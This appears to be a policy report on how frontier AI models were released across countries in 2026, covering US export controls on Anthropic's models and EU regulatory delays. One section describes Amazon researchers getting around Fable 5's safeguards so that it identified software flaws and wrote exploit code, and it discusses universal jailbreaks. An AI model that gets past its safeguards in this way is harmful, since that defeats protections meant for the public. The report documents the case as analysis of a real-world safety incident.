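Mythos 5.2 followed on 9 November, and organisations can apply for it through the same programme or a similar one for life sciences. The UK institute tested the model before its release. Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* lists a price of $8 per million input tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads), down from $25 for Mythos Preview in April. On 30 November, Anthropic's *Verified U.S. public sector cyber defenders can now find and fix hidden* (2026) announced that vetted defenders in the American public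 sector could use Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud, Amazon's separate cloud for US government work.

### OpenAI and Google

OpenAI launched its own security programme, Daybreak, in May. It also reserves unrestricted use of its models' hacking abilities for vetted researchers, governments and companies. On 3 September it began releasing GPT-6 Astra to a limited group of organisations. It said in *GPT-6 Astra* (2026) that paying ChatGPT users and API customers would follow within days. It also said it planned to widen access and loosen the cyber safeguards through Daybreak. The public version refuses advanced hacking requests.

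OpenAI used one name where Anthropic uses two, Fable and Mythos, but the arrangement is similar. Most customers get a model with strict safeguards, and vetted defenders get looser safeguards. The delay for ordinary customers was a matter of days.

With Astra, OpenAI also pledged $1 billion for a global effort to make its defensive tools and training easier to get. An opinion article in Mint pointed out that the companies selling these defences also build the models that make them necessary, and warned against a market that shuts out small firms and public bodies with tight budgets. The article did not report how OpenAI would divide the money among countries. The division matters a lot for a country with few security specialists, because training may help it more than a licence for a model nobody there has time to use.

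Google announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September and also restricted access at first, according to Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* (2026).

### The order by date

| Date in 2026 | Model | Who got access | Where | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Mythos Preview | Twelve launch partners, over 40 unnamed organisations, UK AI Security Institute | US for the launch partners; UK; the rest undisclosed | Repair critical software before similar models spread |
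| 2 June | Mythos Preview | About 150 more organisations, after security checks | More than 15 countries, undisclosed | An attack on most of them could affect over 100 million people |
| 9 June | Fable 5 | General public | Regions that Anthropic serves | Safeguards block the riskiest uses |
| 9 June | Mythos 5 | Partners that already had Mythos Preview | Mostly undisclosed | Too capable for general release without safeguards |
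| End of June | Mythos 5, after the suspension | Small group of defenders and infrastructure providers | US | Approval from the US government |
| 21 August | Mythos 5, scan results only | Claude Enterprise customers | No list of countries | Results are less risky than direct use |
| 1 September | Mythos 5.1 | Small group of vetted organisations | US | Misuse risk; reason for the US limit unclear |
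| From 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | Limited set of organisations, then paying customers | Unclear for the first group | Looser cyber safeguards only for vetted users |
| By 10 September | Mythos 5 | ENISA | EU | Testing, after months of talks |
| 30 September | Gemini 4 Argon | Restricted group | Unclear | Unclear |
| 6 October | Mythos 5.1 | Applicants who pass verification | Regions that Anthropic serves | Defenders need the most capable tools |
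| 9 November | Mythos 5.2 | Applicants who pass verification | Regions that Anthropic serves | The same abilities can help or harm |
| 30 November | Mythos 5.2 in AWS GovCloud | Vetted public-sector defenders | US | Find and fix hidden flaws |

### What decided the order?

The importance of the software explains the April list well. Microsoft, Apple and Google maintain operating systems and browsers that people use everywhere. A Windows fix protects a clinic in Lagos as well as an office in Seattle, if the clinic installs it. Anthropic made this argument after the first month, saying that fixing its partners' code reduces risk for billions of people. The bank JPMorganChase fits less well, because many foreign banks also have tens of millions of customers. Some of those banks may be among the 40 unnamed organisations.

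Importance does not explain the later events as well. Foreign electricity and telephone companies were no less important in September, when Anthropic offered Mythos 5.1 only to American organisations. Huawei's network equipment is also important to many countries, but this made no difference. Importance seems to have determined the order only among organisations that were already eligible.

Political alignment had more to do with eligibility. Anthropic wrote in April that the United States and its allies must keep a decisive lead in AI. All the countries on Enterprise DNA's list have good relations with Washington. But an alliance did not guarantee early access. Companies in France and Germany were reportedly on the June list, while the EU's agency waited until September. After the export order, even close allies had less access than American organisations.

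There is also some evidence that commercial ties influenced access. Amazon, Google and Microsoft were launch partners, and all three sell access to Anthropic's models through their cloud services. In August, an existing Claude Enterprise plan was enough to get scans with Mythos 5. However, Amazon, Google and Microsoft would be on any sensible list of the world's most important software makers, so their inclusion is weak evidence. The launch partners also included the Linux Foundation, a non-profit organisation.

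Britain's early access is the best evidence that safety infrastructure mattered. Its well-funded institute was the only body outside the United States that news reports named as having Mythos in April. The institute had already tested Anthropic's safeguards, and Anthropic described daily contact with the British and American testers during critical periods of that work. A country that builds a good testing institute may therefore get early access because developers find the institute useful, rather than because they have decided that the whole country is ready.

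Later events count against a larger role for safety infrastructure. The British institute had Mythos Preview in April, reportedly did not get Mythos 5.1 in September, and tested Mythos 5.2 before its release in November. Changes in its testers' competence do not explain the gap in September. ENISA already had OpenAI's latest models, including Astra, when it was still waiting for Mythos 5, according to The New Indian Express' *EU's cybersecurity agency tests Mythos AI model after Anthropic grants access* (2026). The agency's capacity does not explain that difference either, since it had the same staff for both companies' models.

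Anthropic checked the security of each organisation separately. This is a sensible way to prevent theft or misuse, since a well-run water company can protect its account even if the local police know little about AI. So nobody has yet tried releasing these models to countries in order of their safety infrastructure.

A firmer answer would need information that Anthropic left out of its April and June announcements: the names of most partners, the full list of countries, and how it estimated the harm from an attack. A list of the organisations that asked for access and were refused would be even more useful. If a refused Brazilian water company met the security requirements and served more people than an American one that received access, the importance of their software did not determine the choice.

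## What happens when a government decides who abroad may use a model?

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before any foreign national could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic could not tell which of its customers were foreign, so it turned both models off for everyone, including Americans. The public regained access to Fable 5 on 1 July. Officials justified the order by citing danger to the United States, and none of their stated reasons concerned how well the affected countries could test a model or cope with its misuse.

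### The executive order of 2 June

Ten days earlier, President Trump had signed an executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), that kept government review of new models voluntary. He gave officials 60 days to agree on a framework with developers for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency uses a classified benchmark to decide which models qualify. The developer of such a model can let the government examine it for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" get it, and can work with the government to choose those partners.

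An earlier draft had a 90-day window. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former White House adviser, called the cut to 30 days a "game changer" because developers could fit the review into their other preparations without delaying a release (Federal News Network, *AI executive order sets stage for new cybersecurity directives*, 2026). But the 30 days end when the trusted partners get the model, and the order doesn't limit how long those partners can have exclusive access, so a customer abroad could wait much longer than a month.

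The order also has no criteria for choosing partners, as Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* points out, and it does not mention foreign partners. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use this influence against companies in conflict with the administration. Anthropic was already in such a conflict. The Defense Department had labelled it a supply chain risk, which barred defence contractors from using its technology, and Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reported that Anthropic was suing to overturn the label.

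Trump said that nothing in this part of the order authorised mandatory licensing of new AI models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement under a different law.

### The letter of 12 June

The letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 on a Friday afternoon, three days after the company released Fable 5 to the public. In it, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company not to give either model to foreign nationals anywhere in the world without a licence, and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to a Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026). The ban covered Anthropic's foreign employees. The company had about 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026).

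Lutnick relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. The department usually controls exports under this law by publishing a rule that applies to every seller of a product. It can also inform a single company by letter that it needs a licence for particular exports. This "is informed" letter is much faster to issue than a published rule, and it binds only the company that receives it.

An ordinary export control would not affect a foreigner who uses a product inside the United States, but the law treats supplying controlled technology to a foreign national in the country as a "deemed export" to that person's home country. The concept suits a laboratory, where a visiting engineer might learn from blueprints how to build something and then go home. Lutnick applied it to the use of a hosted model, so letting a Canadian in Chicago use Fable 5 now counted as an export to Canada.

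The rule also affected people who had never opened an Anthropic account. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns that many companies connect their internal software to a model through its API. If a foreign contractor uses that software, it may send requests to a controlled model without the contractor knowing.

Anthropic already refuses service in certain regions, so it could probably have obeyed a ban on named countries. Nationality is much harder to check. A German in Boston and an American in Berlin may both have a Gmail address and a credit card, and an IP address reveals at most where they are. *Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) explains that the order took effect immediately and that the company had no reliable way to verify nationality in real time. Anthropic could have collected passports from its customers, but hundreds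 of millions of people had access to Fable 5 and it had an hour and a half, so the only safe way to comply was to cut off everyone.

### The government's reason and Anthropic's reply

Lutnick cited an unacceptable risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would obtain the models, according to a Reuters report published by iTnews, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not give Anthropic the facts behind this judgement. The company later learned that the government was responding to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards.

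The two are plausibly linked, because anyone who fully defeated Fable's filters would have Mythos's hacking abilities, and an intelligence service could try that through an account in a third country. US officials had also complained that Mythos had gone to a partner too closely linked to China, reportedly a South Korean telecommunications provider, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026). If they were right, Anthropic's ban on companies with majority Chinese owners had not been enough.

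Anthropic replied that Amazon's researchers had not come close to fully defeating the filters. They had got Fable 5 to identify some software flaws and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic tried the same tasks on less capable models. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 found the same flaws, and all eight models Anthropic listed, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the exploit. On this evidence, using the technique on Fable 5 would have given a Chinese intelligence officer nothing he could not get from Kimi.

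Anthropic had an obvious interest in this result. It also reported that researchers at the Commerce Department's own testing centre had examined the safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. According to The National, at least 100 AI executives, security experts and academics wrote to the government with concerns about its action. The administration's position, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), is that Amazon raised a real problem and Anthropic failed to respond seriously.

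The reply is convincing about the Amazon report, but a universal jailbreak, a technique that unlocks a wide range of dangerous abilities at once, is a harder problem. Anthropic itself expects that someone will eventually find one, and a government that waits for proof may act only after attackers have used it. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but calls for a process set out in law and "grounded in technical facts". It warns that if the government recalled every developer's models over similarly narrow weaknesses, nearly all new releases would stop.

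### Was the order legal?

*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, raises several doubts. The most serious is whether using a hosted model counts as an export at all, since the user receives only answers. The Commerce Department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote access to cloud software was not an export if no technology or source code changed hands, and those opinions were still on its website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act to give the department power over remote access, which there would be little need for if the department already had that power.

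It is also unclear what technology was controlled, because the export rules define technology as information required to develop, produce or use some other item, and Lutnick did not identify the item. The military-intelligence provision he cited concerns particular countries, including China and Russia, yet he required a licence for every foreign person. Mayer Brown found no precedent for that, although it accepted that public reports of the models' hacking abilities gave the department a factual basis for seeing a risk.

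In the Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four members of Congress asked on 18 June whether the department had consulted other agencies and given public notice, as the Export Control Reform Act requires before the department identifies an emerging technology for control. They also asked whether it had given Anthropic a chance to fix the problem first, whether other public models had the same ability, and what would have to happen for the control to end.

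The best defence of Lutnick's requirement is that public notice takes months, while a dangerous jailbreak could spread in hours. That justifies a short emergency order followed by a review, but not a requirement that applies "until further notice", as Lutnick's did.

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the order, arguing that it exceeded the government's powers. The department withdrew the control soon afterwards, which may have left the court with nothing to decide. The underlying question is whether remote use is an export. If it is, the department can decide which foreigners may use almost any American cloud service that it considers sensitive.

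### Organisations that kept an older model

The order named Fable 5 and Mythos 5 but did not cover Mythos Preview, an older model. Some of the roughly 200 organisations in Project Glasswing kept using Mythos Preview throughout the shutdown, according to a Bloomberg report described in The Next Web's *Early users of Anthropic’s Mythos still have access after US order*. Cisco and the industrial security company Dragos confirmed that they still had access.

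ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, was still negotiating terms when the order arrived, and Outlook Business reported that it was then denied access. So an organisation's access in late June could depend on how quickly it had agreed terms in May. Cisco and Dragos kept their access, but both are American, so this does not show that foreign Glasswing members kept theirs.

The exemption also weakens the case for the order. Mythos Preview was a restricted model with strong hacking abilities. If the government feared that a foreign partner would pass these abilities to a hostile intelligence service, it had reason to cover the older model too. Officials may have trusted Glasswing's vetting to prevent this, but Mythos 5 had gone only to organisations that had passed the same vetting.

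### The return of the models

Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials in Washington the following Monday, according to Dawn. On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change at any time. The list had more than 100 US institutions, including large companies and government agencies. He had considered the "diversion risks", the chance that the model would end up with the wrong people, and found the safeguards adequate.

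The government kept its controls on Fable 5 for four days longer than on Mythos 5, although Fable 5 had stricter safeguards. This makes some sense, because the government had checked who would use Mythos 5, while Fable 5 had to be safe even when used by people it had not checked. Amazon had also got around Fable 5's filters.

The order issued two weeks earlier had been based entirely on nationality. Under the new terms, foreign employees of an approved organisation could also use the model, so a person's employer now mattered more than their nationality. A Brazilian engineer at an approved American bank could use Mythos 5, for example, but a bank in São Paulo could not.

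On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, cooperate on protocols for current and future models, and report malicious activity to the government (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Spencer Fane's lawyers point out that he set no criteria for doing so and promised no notice, hearing or appeal.

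Anthropic also added a filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but acknowledged that it would also block more harmless coding requests. Customers in every country therefore regained access to a slightly less useful model, although Anthropic said the technique gave attackers nothing new.

Some organisations still lacked access when the legal control ended. Anthropic was working with the government that day to extend Mythos 5 to its foreign Glasswing partners, and ENISA waited until September. American officials evidently kept some say over who abroad got the model after the licence requirement ended. That informal influence is harder for a foreign government to challenge than the letter was, because there is no document to take to court.

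### The GPT-5.6 preview

OpenAI had a similar experience without receiving an order. On 24 June its chief executive, Sam Altman, told employees that the government had asked the company to give its next model, GPT-5.6, to a short list of partners before a wider release. The list would start with 20 partners, according to a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. Two days later OpenAI began a limited preview and shared the partners' names with the government, but not with the public.

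The restriction covered all three versions of the model. The most capable, Sol, was a large step forward in cybersecurity, though OpenAI judged it to be below the highest risk level in its safety framework. The mid-range version, Terra, performed about as well as GPT-5.5, which was already on the market, and cost half as much. The delay in releasing Terra therefore mostly meant that ordinary customers kept paying the old price for longer.

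OpenAI complied because it thought this was the quickest way to a general release, which it expected within weeks. In *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), it objected to making such a process the long-term default because it keeps the best tools from developers, businesses, security teams and partners in other countries. Altman thought extensive safety testing was reasonable but wrote, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers," according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI defers public roll-out of GPT‑5.6*.

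It is unclear how far the government chose the partners. OpenAI said in its post only that it shared the names with the government, while Semafor described the partners as government-approved. The difference between sharing names and seeking approval may have been small, because OpenAI's managers had just watched a competitor lose its two best models and had good reason not to propose anyone officials might reject. Spencer Fane concludes that the threat of such orders makes the voluntary framework coercive in practice.

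### What became of the voluntary framework?

The administration finished the framework by 3 August, almost exactly on time, and invited AI companies to a meeting the next day. An official confirmed this to reporters but would not describe the framework's contents, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*. The framework was still secret on 10 September, when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared. Robles (2026), in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord*, reports that the White House announced another executive order and an accord with AI companies on 29 September, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them.

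By 13 October the framework had still not appeared. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, described it as a de facto licensing system and said outsiders still did not know which models it covers, who has access to the framework itself, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments. The last question is urgent for Britain because the White House asked in September for new models to be held back from British testers.

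The benchmark should stay secret because its details could help attackers, but this reasoning does not apply to the rules for choosing partners. A foreign hospital or power company that wants early access cannot find out whether it is eligible, what it would have to improve, or whom to ask.

### The country tiers of 2025

The United States had openly sorted countries once before. In January 2025, a week before President Biden left office, the Commerce Department issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which divided the world into three tiers. Eighteen allies, including Britain, Germany and Japan, could buy advanced AI chips with few restrictions. China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes could expect to be refused. All other countries, including Kenya and Poland, faced a national limit on chip imports, with exceptions for small orders and for data-centre companies that met strict security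 standards.

The rule also controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models, those that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train. A company generally needed a licence to send such weights outside the group of allies. Models with published weights were exempt. As Mayer Brown notes, the rule covered weights and not the models themselves, so a Kenyan company could still have used a hosted American model through an API. Lutnick's letter went further by controlling the use of a model whose weights stayed in the United States.

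In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. It objected that the rule would burden American companies and demote dozens of friendly countries to second-tier status. Thirteen months later, the department put every other country on a single tier below the United States.

The 2025 rule had advantages over the letter. The government published it, gave companies months to prepare, and listed the countries in each group. A government in the middle tier could see where it stood and argue for promotion. The rule's main weakness was its crude tiers. Poland faced a cap even though it is a NATO ally and an EU member.

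### Did safety infrastructure matter?

None of these measures sorted countries by their safety infrastructure. The 2025 tiers mainly reflected alliances and the risk that chips or weights would reach China. Singapore was in the middle tier even though it had an AI safety institute, which led the joint testing in ten languages. The security standards for data centres came closest to a test of readiness, but they were meant to prevent theft and didn't assess whether a country could protect its people from fraud or cyberattacks.

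The June order made no distinction between countries. The UK's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, yet British customers lost the model on the same evening as customers in countries with no testers. When the controls ended, Lutnick wrote that the government had spent two weeks ensuring Fable's "alignment" with US interests, according to Fortune (2026).

Judging how well every other country copes with misuse would be slow and intrusive. Preventing diversion and building safety infrastructure overlap a little, because a country that investigates crime well and controls its own exports is less likely to let a model reach unauthorized users. But a government that only wants to prevent diversion has no reason to care whether a foreign hospital can recover from an attack, or to help it prepare.

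The allies complained mostly about dependence. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) observes that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning and had no remedy under their contracts. It recommends that such countries negotiate guarantees of access. Some European lawmakers called the American power to cut off access a "kill switch" and used it to argue for European models.

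The executive order of 2 June addressed weak defences only in the United States. Trump told officials to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including the restricted models where appropriate, because these organisations have few specialists and would struggle to recover from a serious attack. A small hospital in Ghana has the same problem, but it lost access to Fable 5 on 12 June.

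## Why do countries with strict rules sometimes get new AI later?

Companies sometimes release AI late in Europe because European law requires more work before a launch and imposes heavy penalties for failing to comply. Between 2018 and May 2026, four large American developers delayed or withheld about one in nine of their model releases in the EU, mostly because of data protection law. In autumn 2026, Europeans also waited for new AI assistants from OpenAI, Meta and Apple. The EU has much stronger safety infrastructure than most of the world, so it would have been among the first to get these releases if their order had been based on readiness.

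### How often companies delay models in Europe

The fullest count of these delays is in *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK*, by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a British research organisation. Its researchers collected 375 language model releases by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic from June 2018 to May 2026. They compared availability in the EU and UK with availability in the United States, and used public sources to judge the most likely reason for each difference.

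The companies delayed or withheld 11% of the releases in the EU and 7% in the UK. Meta did so most often, for about 26% of its releases in the EU and 15% in the UK. GovAI counted 68 cases, apparently treating the EU and the UK separately, and tentatively named regulation as the main cause of 56. In nine others, the main cause was another factor, such as a shortage of computing power, missing languages or an unfinished product.

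These percentages combine models that arrived late with models that never arrived, so they don't measure how long Europeans waited. They also count minor and flagship models equally. GovAI highlights the length of only one delay, the 71 days Europeans waited for the web app of Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, then the highest-ranked model on a widely used capabilities index. European developers got the API on the same day as Americans, though. The UK never had to wait for the top-ranked model.

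The causes of delays are less certain than the counts, because public sources are partly companies' own statements about themselves, and a company short of chips may prefer to blame a regulator. The study has not been formally peer reviewed and covers only four companies, all American.

Data protection law was the main regulatory barrier, especially where companies trained models on personal data. In 2023 Google postponed its chatbot Bard in the EU after Ireland's data protection regulator raised concerns, according to CEPA, a think tank in Washington. The same regulator's requests led Meta to hold back AI upgrades in Europe in June 2024, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2024). Meta had wanted to train on public posts from Facebook and Instagram. Models that handle images, sound or live video seem to have faced more trouble than text models. OpenAI's video generator Sora was still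 unavailable in the EU and the UK in January 2025, weeks after its launch elsewhere, according to Fortune (2025).

Britain kept the EU's data protection law almost unchanged after Brexit, yet it had fewer delays in getting new AI. GovAI thinks this is because EU regulators enforced the law more aggressively and took longer to explain how it applies to language models. If so, the EU could shorten some delays by giving clearer guidance sooner, without weakening privacy.

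The researchers found no strong evidence that the EU's AI Act had delayed a model. This isn't very reassuring because the Act's duties for general-purpose models covered only the last ten months of the data, and nobody could enforce them until August 2026. Figueiredo (2026) reported that the researchers warned enforcement could still create barriers. *A Longitudinal Measurement of Privacy Policy Evolution for Large Language Models* (2025) offers a little independent support for their finding, since only one of the developers it studied, the French company Mistral, mentioned the Act in its privacy documents. However, one would expect such documents to cite privacy law rather than the AI Act.

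Delays became less common over time. In the first five months of 2026, none of the four companies withheld a publicly released model from the EU or the UK. GovAI suggests that American national security policy may now be the greater barrier, and the EU's wait for Mythos fits that view. In *Data protection rules slow LLM rollout in Europe, study says*, Markeviciute (2026) quotes John Lidiard, who co-wrote the study and wants policymakers to consider delayed access when they design AI rules.

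### What EU law requires before and after a launch

A company generally doesn't need permission to launch an AI model or assistant in the EU, but it must meet certain duties, and regulators can act against it if it doesn't. The three most relevant laws are the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the AI Act, and the Digital Markets Act (DMA), which stops the largest platforms from favouring their own products.

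| Law | What the company must do | What regulators can do afterwards | Does it apply in the UK and Switzerland? |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Have a lawful basis for using personal data; assess high-risk uses in advance, and consult the regulator if the risk stays high | Order the company to stop using the data; fine it up to 4% of worldwide turnover | Both have similar laws of their own |
| DMA | Let rivals' products work with a designated platform as well as its own products do | Order changes; fine it up to 10% of worldwide turnover | No, though the UK has its own rules for large platforms |
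| AI Act, general-purpose models | Document the model, follow copyright law and publish a summary of the training data; test the most powerful models and reduce their risks | Demand information, test the model, restrict or withdraw it; fine the company up to 3% of worldwide turnover | No |

The AI Act's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025 (*Studying AI Act Mentions*, 2026). The Act presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The developer must then notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model for dangerous abilities, protect it against theft and report serious incidents. Developers can use a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. For models on the market before August 2025, developers have until August 2027 to comply.

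Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to enforce these duties through its AI Office, with the powers listed in the table. The AI Office also supervises finished products in which one company developed both the model and the system built on it, according to Travers Smith's *EU agrees to delay key AI Act compliance deadlines*. An assistant that OpenAI builds on its own model is one example.

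So far, missing paperwork does not seem to have kept models off the market. When enforcement began, the AI Accountability Lab in Dublin assessed 39 public summaries of training data and found that another 20 were missing (*Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Even the published summaries were hard to find.

Since the law requires no permit, a company can also launch first and deal with regulators later. After the Chinese developer DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, data protection authorities, security agencies and legislators on several continents began to examine it, according to *DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026). Within days, Italy's regulator ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italians' data. A company with large European revenues has more to lose from such an order than a newcomer does. Strict rules may therefore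 delay cautious, established companies the most, while Europeans can still use products from less careful companies.

### Dots, Muse and Siri AI

OpenAI introduced Dots in late September 2026. Each Dot is an AI agent with its own cloud computer. It can watch a user's email and calendar, operate websites and carry out tasks without waiting for a request. At first, OpenAI offered Dots to individuals only on ChatGPT's expensive Pro plan, and not in the UK, Switzerland or the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein. *OpenAI Takes Dots to ChatGPT Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) reports that some business plans had wider access from the start.

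On 2 December OpenAI opened Dots to Pro customers in those European countries and to subscribers on its cheaper Plus plan worldwide. Ortiz (2026), in *Dots opens up*, attributes the European delay to the extra time that regulatory approvals took, but names no regulator or law. Payments through Dots still work only in the United States.

Meta launched its always-on assistant, Muse, on 8 September. Anthropic released a similar product, Claude Duet, as a research preview in October. Neither had reached European consumers by 3 December. Meta's reason for the delay is unclear.

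Apple was much more explicit. On 8 June it announced Siri AI, a new version of its voice assistant that can read what is on the screen and search a user's messages, emails and photos. Apple's *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU for iOS 27* blamed the DMA for keeping the assistant off iPhones and iPads in the EU. Apple argued that EU regulators would make the company give any rival assistant direct access to private data without proper protection, according to The Straits Times' *Apple delays Siri AI for iPhone users in the EU*. Apple also withheld Siri AI from China, citing local requirements.

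Apple said it had proposed a "Trusted System Agent", through which rival assistants could safely use the same functions as Siri AI, and that the Commission had rejected this and every other proposal. MacRumors' *EU Says Decision Not to Launch Siri AI in Europe Is Apple's* (2026) reports the Commission's reply that Apple had failed to develop a workable solution and had simply asked for an exemption. The Commission's spokesman said an exemption was impossible because it would deny other companies' assistants an equal chance with iPhone users, according to Geo News' *EU rejects Apple blame for delayed Siri AI rollout* (2026). The two accounts are compatible, since Apple may have offered something the Commission thought inadequate and then asked for an exemption.

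Siri AI came out in September. British iPhone owners got it, as ITPro's *Apple launches 'privacy-first' AI upgrade to Siri* notes, and people in the EU could use it on a Mac. Late in the year, Apple let all app developers start connecting their apps to Siri AI, but it was still unavailable on iPhones and iPads in the EU. By then Apple described its talks with the EU as constructive but gave no release date, according to Clubic's *Siri AI va pouvoir agir dans toutes vos applications*.

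| Assistant | Launch in 2026 | Left out at first | Reason given | Early December |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Muse | 8 September | European consumers | Unclear | Still unavailable to them |
| Siri AI on iPhone and iPad | September | EU, China | The DMA; Chinese requirements | No European date |
| Dots, personal plans | Late September | EEA, UK, Switzerland | Regulatory approvals, according to Ortiz | Available since 2 December |

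### Which explanation fits?

The AI Act does not apply in the UK or Switzerland, so it does not explain the first launch of Dots. Both countries do have data protection laws similar to the GDPR. An agent that reads people's email all day raises questions under such laws, including what it may do with messages from people who never consented. Data protection concerns are also consistent with the wider access for business plans, because a company that buys the service usually takes on more of the legal responsibility for its data, while OpenAI bears that responsibility for a private customer.

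OpenAI is unlikely to have excluded the UK just to save effort by treating Europe as one region, because it had separated the UK from the EU a few months earlier, when it brought advertising in ChatGPT to Britain in June and to 31 other European markets in August. A shortage of computing power doesn't explain the exclusion either. Sam Altman told Ortiz that Dots started on the Pro plan partly because they need so much computing, but a Pro customer in Manchester needs no more than one in Chicago.

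Apple left a different set of countries out of the Siri AI release, and that set closely matches where the DMA applies. The Commission has designated the iPhone's and iPad's operating systems under the DMA but not the Mac's, and the DMA does not apply in Britain. If data protection or the AI Act were the obstacle, Apple would have had the same problem on Macs. An analyst quoted by ITPro suggested that Apple's closed cloud system conflicts with EU rules, but that conflict would affect the Mac version too.

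mobiFlip's *Apple und Siri AI in der EU* offers a less flattering explanation: Siri AI was unfinished, many languages were missing, and Apple found the EU a convenient villain. German was indeed missing, but Siri AI works in French and English, and iPhone owners in Paris and Dublin can't use it while those in London can. An unfinished product might explain why Apple was in no hurry to settle the dispute. It does not explain where Apple drew the line.

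The evidence on Muse is too thin for a test like this. Meta's record of European delays makes data protection a reasonable guess.

### A check or a bargaining tactic?

A company can use a delay to examine a product and change it, but also to press for a change in the law, because customers who miss out may blame their politicians. According to CEPA, many European policymakers suspected the second motive, while the companies said they were only being prudent. Companies do raise the availability of their products when they lobby. In *The EU Code of Practice and future of AI in Europe*, OpenAI announced that it would sign the code and urged the EU to assess how its rules might affect the availability of AI. That is a fair request, but it also reminds the EU that it could lose access to some products.

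Outsiders can best judge a company's motive for a delay by the work it does in the meantime. In two EU launches, people could see what the company had changed. Digiday's *OpenAI’s ads business hits Europe at the six month mark* describes the preparation for advertising in ChatGPT. The GDPR generally requires consent for personalised advertisements. OpenAI updated its privacy terms in June, published a new EU privacy policy on 14 August and started showing advertisements in the EU ten days later. When Google's Bard reached the EU in 2023 after a delay, the Irish regulator said Google had given users more information and control.

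Dots probably belong with these cases, since two months is far too short to get an EU law changed. OpenAI could confirm this by publishing its privacy risk assessment and a list of differences between the European and American versions. If there are no differences, the delay may still have allowed a useful check that found nothing wrong, but OpenAI would need a dated assessment to show it.

The delay of Siri AI looks more like bargaining. Apple had called for the repeal of the DMA the year before, it publicly blamed the regulators three months before the launch, and the Commission says Apple wanted an exemption. mobiFlip also relayed a rumour that the talks improved after Apple and the EU settled a separate dispute about alternative app stores. If that settlement helped release Siri AI, the delay was at least partly a bargaining chip, because app stores don't affect whether a voice assistant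 protects private data.

Apple's privacy argument could still be sound. Giving a badly made assistant access to every message on a phone is dangerous, and a regulator that wants more competition may underestimate this. *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe* (Stan, 2026) also points to an earlier, similar standoff, which Apple ended by bringing its delayed AI features to European iPhones in April 2025 with the DMA still in force. Apple could publish the design of its Trusted System Agent, and the Commission could publish its reasons for rejecting it. Independent security engineers could then judge whether the design gave rivals a fair chance and whether a more open one would have put users' data at risk.

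## Does holding a model back protect a country with weak safeguards?

Holding a model back from one country protects it only against harm that depends on people using the model there. That protection lasts only until anyone can download a similar model, which takes roughly four to eight months according to estimates from 2026. The country can gain a good deal if it spends those months preparing. Otherwise it may end up worse off, because attackers abroad can use the model while its own defenders cannot.

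### The argument from weak resilience

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) describes harm from AI as a chain of events. A developer builds a capability, it spreads to users, somebody uses it dangerously, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Staged release slows the spread. A society adapts to the later events by avoiding dangerous uses, defending against them and remedying the damage.

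Governments can deter AI-assisted attacks on a power grid by agreeing to prosecute attackers across borders. Grid companies can repair flaws in their software before anyone exploits them. If an attack succeeds anyway, hospitals with backup generators will keep running, and engineers who have practised restarting the grid will restore power sooner.

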